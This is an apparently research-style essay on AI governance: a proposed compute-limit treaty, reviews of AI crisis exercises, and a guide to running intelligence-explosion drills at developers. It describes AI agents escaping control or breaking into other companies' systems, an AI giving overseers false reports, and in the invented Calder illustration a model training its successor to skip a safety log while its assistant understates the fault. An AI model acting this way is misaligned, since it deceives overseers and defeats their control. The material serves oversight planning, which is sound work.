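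Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos because they leave fewer distinctive signs. A silo is a large, fixed structure with one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it. A training run takes place inside an ordinary data center, on chips that might be used to serve customers the next day, and the building would look the same from outside. Anthropic also distinguishes detecting a violation from the harder task of verifying that nobody has committed one. An inspector can detect a violation by finding one secret run, but would have to account for every large group of chips to verify compliance.

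Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more optimistic about verification than Anthropic. AI chips are expensive and specialized, frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies make them. Goldstein also considers control of the chip supply chain essential, and notes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates semiconductor manufacturing. Anthropic is still partly right to call the inputs to training "general-purpose," because the same specialized chips can train a new model or run an old one. Governments can count the chips, but a count doesn't reveal how they are being used.

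Under the proposed treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how people use them. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centers through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what each chip was doing.

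The treaty would limit training by the total number of calculations:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful calculations a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach the prohibited level. The chip limit would therefore work well against large secret runs but poorly against medium-sized ones.

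Better software would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, the hidden chips could produce a model as capable as today's prohibited ones in less than three months. If software improved ten times as fast, the limit would weaken this much in about ten weeks.

For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. The ban would exempt specialized uses such as self-driving cars.

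AI research agents make that ban much harder to enforce. With 30,000 agents running at once, as on Anthropic's internal platform in August, a small team might do work that once needed a large staff, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview. The agents would also run on an existing model, which the treaty allows, so their chips could look much like those serving customers. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control how people run existing models. This would require more intrusive inspections. They want a treaty in force before AI reaches that point. Since AI already leads about a quarter of the research at one major developer, a new treaty would probably need those inspections from the start.

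### The treaty's terms and its price

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the initial members of its executive council. Each could use its own intelligence services to check the other, because neither is likely to trust an international inspector completely. They would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all intellectual tasks), members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

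MacAskill's convention would begin with a one-month pause once experts had identified an intelligence explosion. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin as soon as countries agreed to it and could last for decades. They don't want to wait for a warning sign because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and because delay would let chips spread to more places, some of them secret. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions include strong protection against misuse and several years of success at solving misalignment problems.

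The treaty would require large sacrifices. It would prohibit training above 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the level at which California's new law starts to cover models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24, so companies could no longer train new models at a scale they had already reached. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers. They argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

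Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is and how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thought the risk much lower, or expected AI to solve the safety problems quickly, could reasonably prefer a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI systems used for research may be misaligned, and that relying on them to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble. They also concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

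A country could also leave the treaty and use its remaining chips to restart development quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might mean that restarting takes a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of existing AI. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips, so other countries would have to notice a withdrawal and respond quickly.

They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the full treaty and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Chan and colleagues recommend some measures that rival governments could adopt without agreeing to pause, such as sharing reports of AI incidents and agreeing on which early signs of an intelligence explosion to report. Governments could also clarify how they would respond if another country rapidly expanded its automated AI research. These measures would demand much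 less of governments than a treaty and would give officials some practice in checking each other's claims.

Governments could share incident reports only as fast as companies understood their own incidents. If the United States and China had agreed before July 2026 to report serious AI break-ins within a day, OpenAI's agents could still have spent more than a week inside other companies' systems before the US government had anything to report. A requirement to report unexplained agent activity could have produced a warning on June 27.

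## What crisis exercises have shown so far

OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27 but chose not to. A crisis exercise lets people make that kind of mistake when nothing is at stake, then work out why they made it. Researchers have run such exercises about advanced AI since 2017, mostly with players standing in for the ministers and executives who would make the real decisions. They have learned a fair amount about how governments might handle an AI crisis that everyone can see. They know much less about the earlier stage, when AI systems are speeding up research inside a company and only insiders have noticed.

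### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play, and researchers meeting at Oxford turned it into a structured game in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its "soft," "hard" and "cyber"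 power.

Nobody in the game plays the AI. If a team builds the most advanced kind of system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe. The game has a simple feedback loop, because some advances increase a team's capacity for further research, and the company teams tend to pursue those first. But the players choose every project themselves, so they never have to run a company whose AI systems have made research decisions that its leaders missed.

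When research was public, the company teams almost always ended up in a race. They stressed safety to the government teams but put most of their effort into building more capable systems, then rushed to fill gaps in safety research as they neared the end of the race. Many teams behaved well in public but secretly broke their promises. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Government teams mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Some acted firmly on safety early in the game, then dropped it for other goals.

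Several teams often finished in the same final turn. Each system then needs its own safety roll, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. A race in this game is therefore dangerous even if every developer is fairly careful. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one developer, 64% with two and 51% with three.

The games also have some bearing on MacAskill's plan for a one-month convention. Players who tried to negotiate at the end, with advanced AI about to arrive, usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did sign an agreement, one side often broke it within minutes. The best results came from teams that recognized the problem early, built trust over several game years and agreed on strict verification. This supports negotiating before an intelligence explosion begins. The games provide little evidence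 about whether a month would be enough, since the players had only the last part of an afternoon.

Some of the findings follow directly from the rules. Governments fell behind, which is unsurprising because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and limited each team to two policy actions per turn. The game is better evidence about behavior that the rules allow but do not require, such as signing a treaty and secretly breaking it.

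The evidence is also less independent than one might expect from 43 games. Three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and supplied the reflections that the paper analyzes. They had completed a report form for only 17 of the games. Five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, whose members are generally very aware of AI risks. In at least 20 others, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Four games were for groups from AI companies. Those games may have taught the companies' staff something, but when a facilitator splits a company's group into four teams, most of the staff play roles unlike their own jobs.

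### A game about automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built an exercise much closer in subject to an intelligence-explosion drill. It grew out of the group's work on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional American developer, OpenBrain. OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate its research, and each generation of agents speeds up work on the next. By September 2027 in the story, the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The story then branches, depending on whether a committee of executives and officials keeps using a system that shows signs of misalignment.

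Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises while they were writing the scenario. One player acts as the AI systems, while others play company leaders and governments. Unlike dice, a player can respond to what the overseers do, for example by giving them a false report when they rely on the AI to check its successor. But the results then depend heavily on that player's skill and attitude. Someone who wants an exciting game may plot against the overseers more readily than a real system would, while a cautious player may make oversight look too easy.

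These games informed a forecast, which then became the setting for later games. A similar ending in those later games would only weakly confirm the forecast, because both start from the same assumptions about how fast research accelerates. If r were below 1, the same players might have had years to act.

### RAND's rogue agents

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs AI exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. Usually, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator acts as national security advisor. The players hear a briefing, discuss what to recommend and then hear a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened. They don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

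*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that began in spring 2025. In the first briefing, a huge cyberattack has hit drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators blame AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

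The players argued most about who had launched the attack, because the answers called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, many players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter a strike on Taiwan. If rogue agents had done it, the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised.

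Players in all four games also doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which machines were most dangerous and whether anyone could switch off only those. Chan and colleagues advise governments to arrange with data center operators to pause specific AI workloads, which would meet a similar need.

The players had found a real weakness. Even OpenAI, with direct access to its own systems, took more than three weeks after the first alert to recognize its agents' part in the Hugging Face incident. In RAND's scenario, the government would have had to ask the owners of the affected networks for much of the information it needed. The answer came within a week in the game, but a real president might have to wait longer.

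These games are less useful for deciding how to respond. RAND writes the second briefing beforehand, so players hear that the agents have spread and the crisis has worsened, however well they responded in the first hour. Smith and colleagues list the information, capabilities and plans that players wanted, and leave judgments about policy until RAND has run each scenario many more times.

The mix of players also varied widely between games. In one game, all 11 players had government experience, while in another only one of the 12 did. Of the 50 people who took part overall, seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend such meetings, ten had worked as government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

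No AI system in the Robot Insurgency scenario builds a better one. The agents spread but do not accelerate, so players have as much time to think in the second turn as in the first. In an intelligence explosion, they would have less time to think.

### RAND's wider set of games

RAND has also pooled observations from 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Two concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The pooled report deals with a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse." That is a wide range of problems for 26 games, or about five per scenario. Advice that comes up in both an energy crisis and a loss of technical control may well be sound, but it will tend to be general.

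Cyber Surprise is the exercise that comes closest to AI research automation. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter post about RAND's report on six sessions in 2025, describes the scenario. American intelligence discovers a Chinese system that can automate software engineering. As the system repairs weaknesses in Chinese networks, the United States starts to lose access to those networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests China is responsible, but the system might have escaped its operators' control.

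Many players proposed aggressive action, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using American access to it before that access disappeared, and some suggested trying to obtain the model itself. They had little idea how capable the system was or how far comparable American models had progressed. Their ignorance of American models would be easier to fix, because the US government could require developers to report on them.

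The players' aggression suggests that announcing the start of an intelligence explosion could be dangerous, because a rival might see the announcement as its last chance to attack. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, too, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. But players in both games could start a war without facing real consequences, while real officials would have lawyers, allies and military commanders to slow them down. RAND has since begun testing Breakwater, a game about when rivals might use force or cyberattacks to hold back each other's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) treats the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, which seems the right level of confidence.

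Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND also ran seven two-hour games in which China exploits American anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a campaign that uses job losses and safety fears to stir up unrest, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They concluded that the campaign worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing.

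That finding matters for any decision to slow AI research. If a developer or a government had announced a pause during this scenario, many people might have taken it as proof of a coming catastrophe or as a cover story. State and local officials would probably have faced the public first, and the players found that these officials might have to do so without clear communication with federal agencies.

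RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26 games, played from April 2025 to May 2026, with business and civil society leaders among the players. Players worried that AI would replace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programs could respond, and that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They also saw no easy way out of the competition with China, because adopting AI faster could cause unrest at home and slowing down could lose ground abroad. The games are useful preparation for the effects of advanced AI, but they offer little help to a board deciding whether to start a training run.

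Adding these totals together would probably count some games twice, because the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets of 26 games and the periods overlap. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games, some of which may also appear in the pooled report. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND has run hundreds of simulations, but RAND has published findings from far fewer.

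### Exercises with serving officials

Three exercises in Europe gave participants roles much closer to their real jobs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as members of a cabinet. RAND Europe ran the program with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

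Criminals in the scenario use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the government can put pressure on the company. Then another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download and run it. The officials lose most of their influence because there is no longer a single company to pressure.

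Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on the developer's assessment, which might have been biased. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. A real government might feel the same reluctance if its leading developer reported a sudden acceleration, particularly after years of promoting that developer as a national asset.

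This is some of the best evidence from any AI exercise, because the players were serving officials and the delay arose from their own uncertainty. But it comes from only three sessions on one scenario, and the method has no comparison group. If Shamir and colleagues had given half of the groups a threshold in advance, they could have seen whether those groups acted sooner or instead argued about whether the crisis had reached it. The dispute over Anthropic's doubling test suggests that the groups would still have argued to some extent.

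The think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. In CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organizers urge governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, though they call their findings preliminary.

Across these exercises, players repeatedly asked for better plans, faster attribution and independent knowledge of what AI systems can do. This agreement is encouraging, but RAND's method partly produces it, because its analysts look for the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that players want, including ones players only imply in discussion. Almost any group facing an unfamiliar crisis will also want more information and a better plan. The exercises have not yet shown that groups make better decisions when they have them.

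### Who has rehearsed an intelligence explosion

An intelligence-explosion drill needs AI systems that speed up AI research and leaders who make the decisions they would make in reality. None of the main exercises so far has fully had both.

| Exercise | What determines the AI's behavior | Does AI speed up AI research? | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Game rules, the facilitator and dice | In a simple form | Groups from universities, think tanks, AI companies and elsewhere |
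| AI Futures Project | A player | Yes, this is the main subject | Invited players in assigned roles |
| Robot Insurgency | A script | No | Current and former officials, and analysts |
| Cyber Surprise | A script | Not directly, though AI automates software engineering | Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials |
| Societal Warfare | A script about a Chinese campaign | No | Former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers |
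| European cabinet exercises | A script about criminals using a model | No | Serving senior officials |

None of these exercises was designed to test a frontier developer's own chief executive and directors on the decisions they would face together. Governments have come closer, since serving officials have played in Europe and in some of RAND's American games, but they usually played someone more senior than themselves. An adviser who plays a minister and recommends a shutdown learns something about the minister's problem, but the game does not prepare the actual minister.

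AI developers also hold their own exercises, but the public knows very little about them. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* summarizes an October 2026 Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately preparing for a rogue AI that damages financial services, telecommunications or utilities. The preparations reportedly covered how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios," and added that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

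OpenAI's statement refers to "teams," which could mean the chief executive and directors or a group of security engineers. It gives no findings and names nobody responsible for acting on them. The scenarios Axios describes start after an AI has caused serious damage. By then, the company would already have made the decisions where oversight matters most, such as whether to let a new model work on its successor. Practicing how to explain a disaster to Congress is useful, but it mainly trains communication skills.

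By December 2026, no developer or government appeared to have announced the kind of drill the Anthropic Institute asked about in May. Companies may have held one privately. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether it went well, and other developers cannot learn from it.

### Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

Other fields have rehearsed for disasters for decades, and some of those disasters later happened. In October 2016, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of its plans for an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons took part. Public Health England concluded in its report that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, including a need for more capacity in social care for older and disabled people.

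Officials acted on some of the exercise's lessons. They drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which gave the government a head start on the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But when Covid-19 arrived, more than three years after the exercise, they had finished work on fewer than half of the lessons. From late 2018, the government had diverted staff from pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

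In its first report, in July 2024, Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic, and Cygnus had the same fault. The exercise started in the seventh week of an influenza outbreak, when the disease was already widespread, so the players practiced coping with large numbers of sick and dead people rather than stopping the disease early through mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, had dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that officials did not follow up well enough.

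AI exercises that begin after rogue agents have spread across the world may start too late. They prepare governments to cope with a loss of control, but the best chance of preventing one may come months earlier, when a developer notices that its research is accelerating.

The government also did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had published a leaked copy. Care homes and local councils could have used its warnings before the pandemic, and publication would have made the unfinished work harder to ignore. The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Those deadlines would be a clear improvement for pandemics, but they could be too slow for AI. At five times today's pace, a developer would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the six months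 before the action plan was due.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States had a similar warning much closer to the COVID-19 pandemic. From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a new influenza virus that tourists carry home from China. The final exercise, in August, lasted four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals, local health departments and companies. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die.

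The department's draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request supplies, and the federal government lacked the money for a severe pandemic. American manufacturers could not produce enough masks and other protective equipment. Many of these problems returned within months, when states competed with one another for masks and ventilators.

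In September 2019, before the department finished its draft report, President Trump had signed an order to modernize influenza vaccine production. The order addressed a real weakness, but it could not settle who was in charge or provide the missing masks. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in China only about two months after the draft. That was too little time to rebuild a supply chain, but enough to clarify how a state should ask for help.

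Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both identified serious weaknesses accurately, which is a good argument for holding exercises. But the governments that ran them left those weaknesses unfixed, so the two cases are poor evidence that exercises alone improve readiness. It is impossible to know how much worse the response would have been without the exercises, because participants may have worked together better in ways that nobody recorded.

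### Nuclear plants and the power to demand a repair

American nuclear plants have had much stronger reasons to fix the problems found in their exercises. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators made emergency exercises a condition of running a plant. Each plant has generally had to hold a full exercise every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant's staff, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the state and local officials who would warn or evacuate residents.

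If FEMA finds a failure serious enough to put the public at risk, the officials responsible normally have 120 days to fix it and show that they have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also give a plant four months to fix major problems with emergency preparedness, then decide whether to shut the reactor down. British officials could postpone their work on Cygnus for a year without risking a comparable shutdown.

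The commission also measures performance between the large exercises. Plant staff have to classify an emergency correctly, notify state and local authorities, and recommend action to protect the public. They usually have 15 minutes to classify the emergency and another 15 to send the notification. The commission tracks the share of these tasks that staff complete accurately and on time over two years, and a result below 90% brings closer supervision and more inspectors.

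This system makes a bad result hard to ignore, and it tests the people who would handle the emergency. On-call staff at an AI developer could get a similar score, such as the share of staged alerts for which they paused the right activity within 30 minutes. A board's decision about whether to stop a training run would be much harder to score, because experts may disagree about the right answer even afterward.

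No American nuclear plant has had an accident requiring a mass evacuation since Three Mile Island, so the scores mostly measure how well people perform in exercises. Staff can become good at exercises without becoming equally good at emergencies. By 2011, the commission was concerned that scenarios had become so predictable that participants were learning what to expect, including a large release of radiation. It began requiring more varied scenarios, including some that escalate quickly, some that start with an armed attack and some in which little or no radiation escapes.

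## Designing, running and judging a drill

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider war games about an intelligence explosion, but no standard procedure for running one exists. The closest is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which American emergency planners use to rehearse floods, chemical spills and attacks. Most of it suits an AI developer, but it needs changes because people may disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has started, nothing clearly marks its end, and leaders may ask for advice from the AI systems that have gone wrong.

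### Choosing the decisions and the players

Planners should choose which decisions to test before they write the scenario. If they start with a gripping story, such as AI agents taking over a power grid, they may end up testing how people react to terrible news. The drill would then leave out the decision that mattered, perhaps whether to stop a training run three weeks before the takeover.

An intelligence explosion would force a developer to decide whether a measurement is a warning sign, whether it meets a threshold, whether to stop work, what to tell the government and when to restart. A half-day exercise can cover two or three of these decisions. The early ones deserve more attention because past AI exercises have mostly begun after the damage was visible, though the later ones make for livelier discussion.

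FEMA wants each drill objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, using the city's notification system and following its emergency plan. An AI developer's objective might require a quorum of the board's safety committee to meet within ten hours of a report that a doubling in the pace of research cannot be ruled out.

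A decision to stop a training run is harder to score than a public alert. Planners can avoid this problem by testing a decision that company policy already settles. If the policy doesn't settle it, they can score whether the right people decided in time and wrote down their reasons, and discuss the choice itself without scoring it.

The players should be the people who would actually make these decisions. At a developer, that means the staff who read the measurements, the on-call engineers, the executive responsible for safety, the chief executive and enough directors for a valid vote. FEMA recommends a written "extent of play agreement" on how far each organization will take part. For a board, the agreement should name individual directors, since the board could otherwise meet its commitment by sending one person.

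Real government officials can take part in a drill, or exercise staff can play them. Real officials would learn what they can legally do and whom they would call, but arranging their attendance could take months, and the company would have to show them sensitive information. It is much quicker to have staff play the officials from what FEMA calls a simulation cell, a room from which staff send messages on behalf of everyone who isn't taking part. However, employees may unconsciously play a more patient official than the company would really face, so a former official would be better. Exercise staff should also play any rival company, because a real competitor would learn how the developer behaves under pressure.

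### Discussion, tabletop or live test

Anthropic's agenda asks for a "fire drill" and then describes a tabletop exercise. FEMA treats these as different things. A tabletop is a discussion of a scenario, while a drill has people carry out a single function and compares the result with an established standard. The main options for a developer are:

| Form | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
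|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Write or revise a plan | Gaps in the policy | Whether anyone would follow it |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss their decisions as a scenario unfolds | Confusion about who has authority | How long each step really takes |
| Game | Compete in teams, with consequences for each move | How rivals and governments might react to one another | Whether the company's own procedures work |
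| Functional exercise | Do their real jobs in real time, with simulated consequences | Delays in noticing, calling and voting | Whether the agents stop |
| Drill with a live workload | Stop real agents doing harmless work | Failures in the stop command | Whether leaders would give the order |

A company with no written threshold should begin with a workshop, because a drill needs clear procedures to test. After that, a tabletop exercise is the cheapest way to find disagreements about authority. FEMA recommends building up to more complex exercises over several years. AI developers probably don't have that long, but they could move from a workshop to a live test within a few months.

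The live test is the part of a drill that developers are most likely to skip, but it is the only part that can show whether a stop order works. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A suitable workload would be agents repeating published experiments with known results, on computers that serve no customers. The company would then lose some computing time if the stop command failed, and nobody outside would notice if it stopped too much.

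Harmless agents won't try to avoid being stopped, so success with them doesn't show that the company could stop agents that resist. Engineers can make the test harder by adding simple programs that restart themselves or move their jobs to another machine. These programs cover only the tricks engineers have thought of, but many failures would probably be mundane, such as a forgotten cloud account.

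A company also has to notice a problem before it can stop it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Testing detection and shutdown separately is useful, but it misses the delay that often occurs between them, while someone decides whether the alert is serious enough to escalate to a senior manager.

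### Writing the scenario

FEMA's planners write a master scenario events list, a timetable of everything that should happen in the exercise. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it tests. Some entries are injects, which give players new information that forces a decision. Others are actions that planners expect from the players. Organizers use a contingency inject only if players miss an expected action, so that one early mistake doesn't prevent players from reaching the later decisions.

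Planners also need a separate record of what is true in the scenario. Suppose one player asks when the successor's training began and another asks how much data it used. Without the record, two staff members might invent contradictory answers, and the players would then spend an hour investigating a discrepancy nobody intended.

The ambiguous start of an intelligence explosion is hard to reproduce in a drill. If the drill began with a message about accelerating research, players would immediately recognize a signal that they might overlook in real life. One solution is to send them routine exercise reports for several days, all with the same label, and hide the change in one of them. Planners should also write a version in which the change has an innocent explanation, such as a new way of counting tasks. Otherwise, players who know that every exercise contains a real emergency can get a perfect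 score by always stopping.

Planners also have to decide whether players can consult an AI assistant. Banning it would show what people can do by themselves, but would be unrealistic at a company whose staff use AI for most of their work. Using a real assistant is more realistic, but it might recognize the exercise or find the planners' files. A good compromise is for exercise staff to write the assistant's answers in advance, making some accurate and others subtly wrong. Evaluators can then see whether players check the answers against evidence that the AI didn't produce.

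Planners should store the scenario files on systems that the company's AI agents can't read. Otherwise, a player who asks an assistant about tomorrow's calendar could accidentally learn the scenario in advance. The files could also end up in a future model's training data and teach that model how the company would try to stop it.

Long preparation is a problem in a fast-moving field. FEMA describes up to five formal planning meetings for an exercise, although small exercises can combine or skip some. A developer that spent six months on a scenario might finish after its staff had replaced the models and monitoring tools the scenario described. It makes sense to keep one basic story and update its figures shortly before each exercise.

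### Setting the clock

Players need enough time pressure to expose delays, but if the clock runs too fast, the drill will measure only how quickly they can talk. If planners compress six weeks into a seven-hour day, each scenario day lasts ten minutes. A 30-minute phone call would use up three scenario days, so nobody could fairly measure how long it takes to assemble the board.

Planners can avoid this by presenting the slow build-up as a set of past reports, then running the response in real time. Later, they can jump ahead to the next decision. If progress accelerates as in the central estimate, from five to ten times today's pace in about two months, a second round might start eight weeks later with the same players and half as much time between events.

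At least one exercise should begin at an inconvenient time, such as a Friday night, because AI agents keep working when directors are harder to reach. If planners tell participants only that an exercise will happen sometime during a two-week period, they can test availability without completely surprising anyone.

The last inject should be a request to resume work, because a company that has stopped its agents still has to decide what would make it safe to restart them. Players who can't say what evidence they would need have found a serious gap in their policy, even if they stopped everything on time.

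### Running it and keeping score

Controllers deliver the injects, and a director can halt the exercise. A real alert may well arrive partway through, since large developers run tens of thousands of agents. Everyone should know a phrase that means "this is real" and drop the exercise whenever they hear it.

Evaluators take notes but don't help the players. FEMA allows one person to be both controller and evaluator when staff are short. That is risky if the company hopes to show the results to a regulator, because someone who spent weeks writing an inject may be too generous to players who almost understood it. An outsider should keep the official score and take times from phone records and system logs, since players tend to remember their delays as shorter than they were.

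Players should meet as soon as the exercise ends, while they still remember why they hesitated. The evaluators then write the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and who must fix what by when. FEMA expects organizations to track each repair until it is complete, and it applies the same standard to repairs as to objectives. To meet that standard, "Improve communication with the board" would have to become something like "The company secretary gives each director's deputy a vote by March 14."

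### Illustration: two days at an invented company

Calder is an imaginary frontier developer, and every figure in this example is invented. Its current model, Calder 5, does much of the research on a successor, Calder 6. Calder's threshold is a pace of progress twice its old baseline. Its policy has two rules:

- If any assessor cannot rule out that pace, at least three of the five directors on the safety committee must meet within ten hours.
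- If the successor also has an unexplained fault, the committee must stop every agent working on it.

The planners combine a functional exercise with a live test. Players use their usual desks and phones. On an isolated group of computers, 2,000 real agents repeat old experiments, standing in for the agents that build Calder 6. For a week beforehand, staff receive exercise copies of the company's daily measurement report, with nothing unusual in them. Timing starts with Tuesday's copy.

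| Time | Inject | Who must decide | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | The daily report shows that AI now leads 48% of research, up from 30% six weeks ago | Head of measurement | Whether to warn the safety officer |
| 12:00 | Calder's own assessors estimate the pace at 1.7 times the baseline, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 | Safety officer | Whether to call the committee |
| 14:00 | An embedded evaluator estimates 2.4 times, with a range of 1.8 to 3.2 | Safety officer and chief executive | Whether to wait until the assessors agree |
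| 16:00 | An engineer checks 200 of the training examples that Calder 5 wrote and approved for Calder 6; nine teach it to skip a safety log | Head of training | Whether to set the data aside and tell the committee |
| 16:30 | The company's AI assistant, which runs on Calder 5, says the fault affects fewer than one example in 1,000 and is harmless | Safety committee | Whether to rely on this |
| Wednesday 08:00 | A rival announces a model that it says does research twice as fast | Chief executive and committee | Whether to stop, or stay stopped |
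| 10:00 | A government official asks whether Calder's research is accelerating, whether it has stopped and whether officials can examine Calder 6 | Chief executive and chief lawyer | What to disclose, and who may disclose it |
| 13:00, if nobody has ordered a stop | The engineer finds the same fault in a second batch of data | Safety committee | Whether to stop |
| 17:00 | The research director asks to restart | Safety committee | What evidence to require |

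Several of these injects contain traps. For example, Calder's own assessors report a figure below the threshold, but their range includes two, so the policy requires a meeting even before the outside evaluator reports. Players who spend the afternoon arguing about which estimate is right have misunderstood the rule, which doesn't require them to settle that question before meeting.

Players can discover that the assistant's answer is wrong. Nine faulty examples out of 200 is 4.5%, or about 1,800 in a set of 40,000. The assistant's figure would mean fewer than 40. Players don't need to understand machine learning to notice this, but someone has to compare the two messages and remember that Calder 5 approved the faulty examples.

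The rival's announcement adds pressure without changing the rule. If Calder's directors decide that their policy is too strict for a competitive market, they should change it after the exercise, when they have time to think, rather than during it in response to a competitor's press release.

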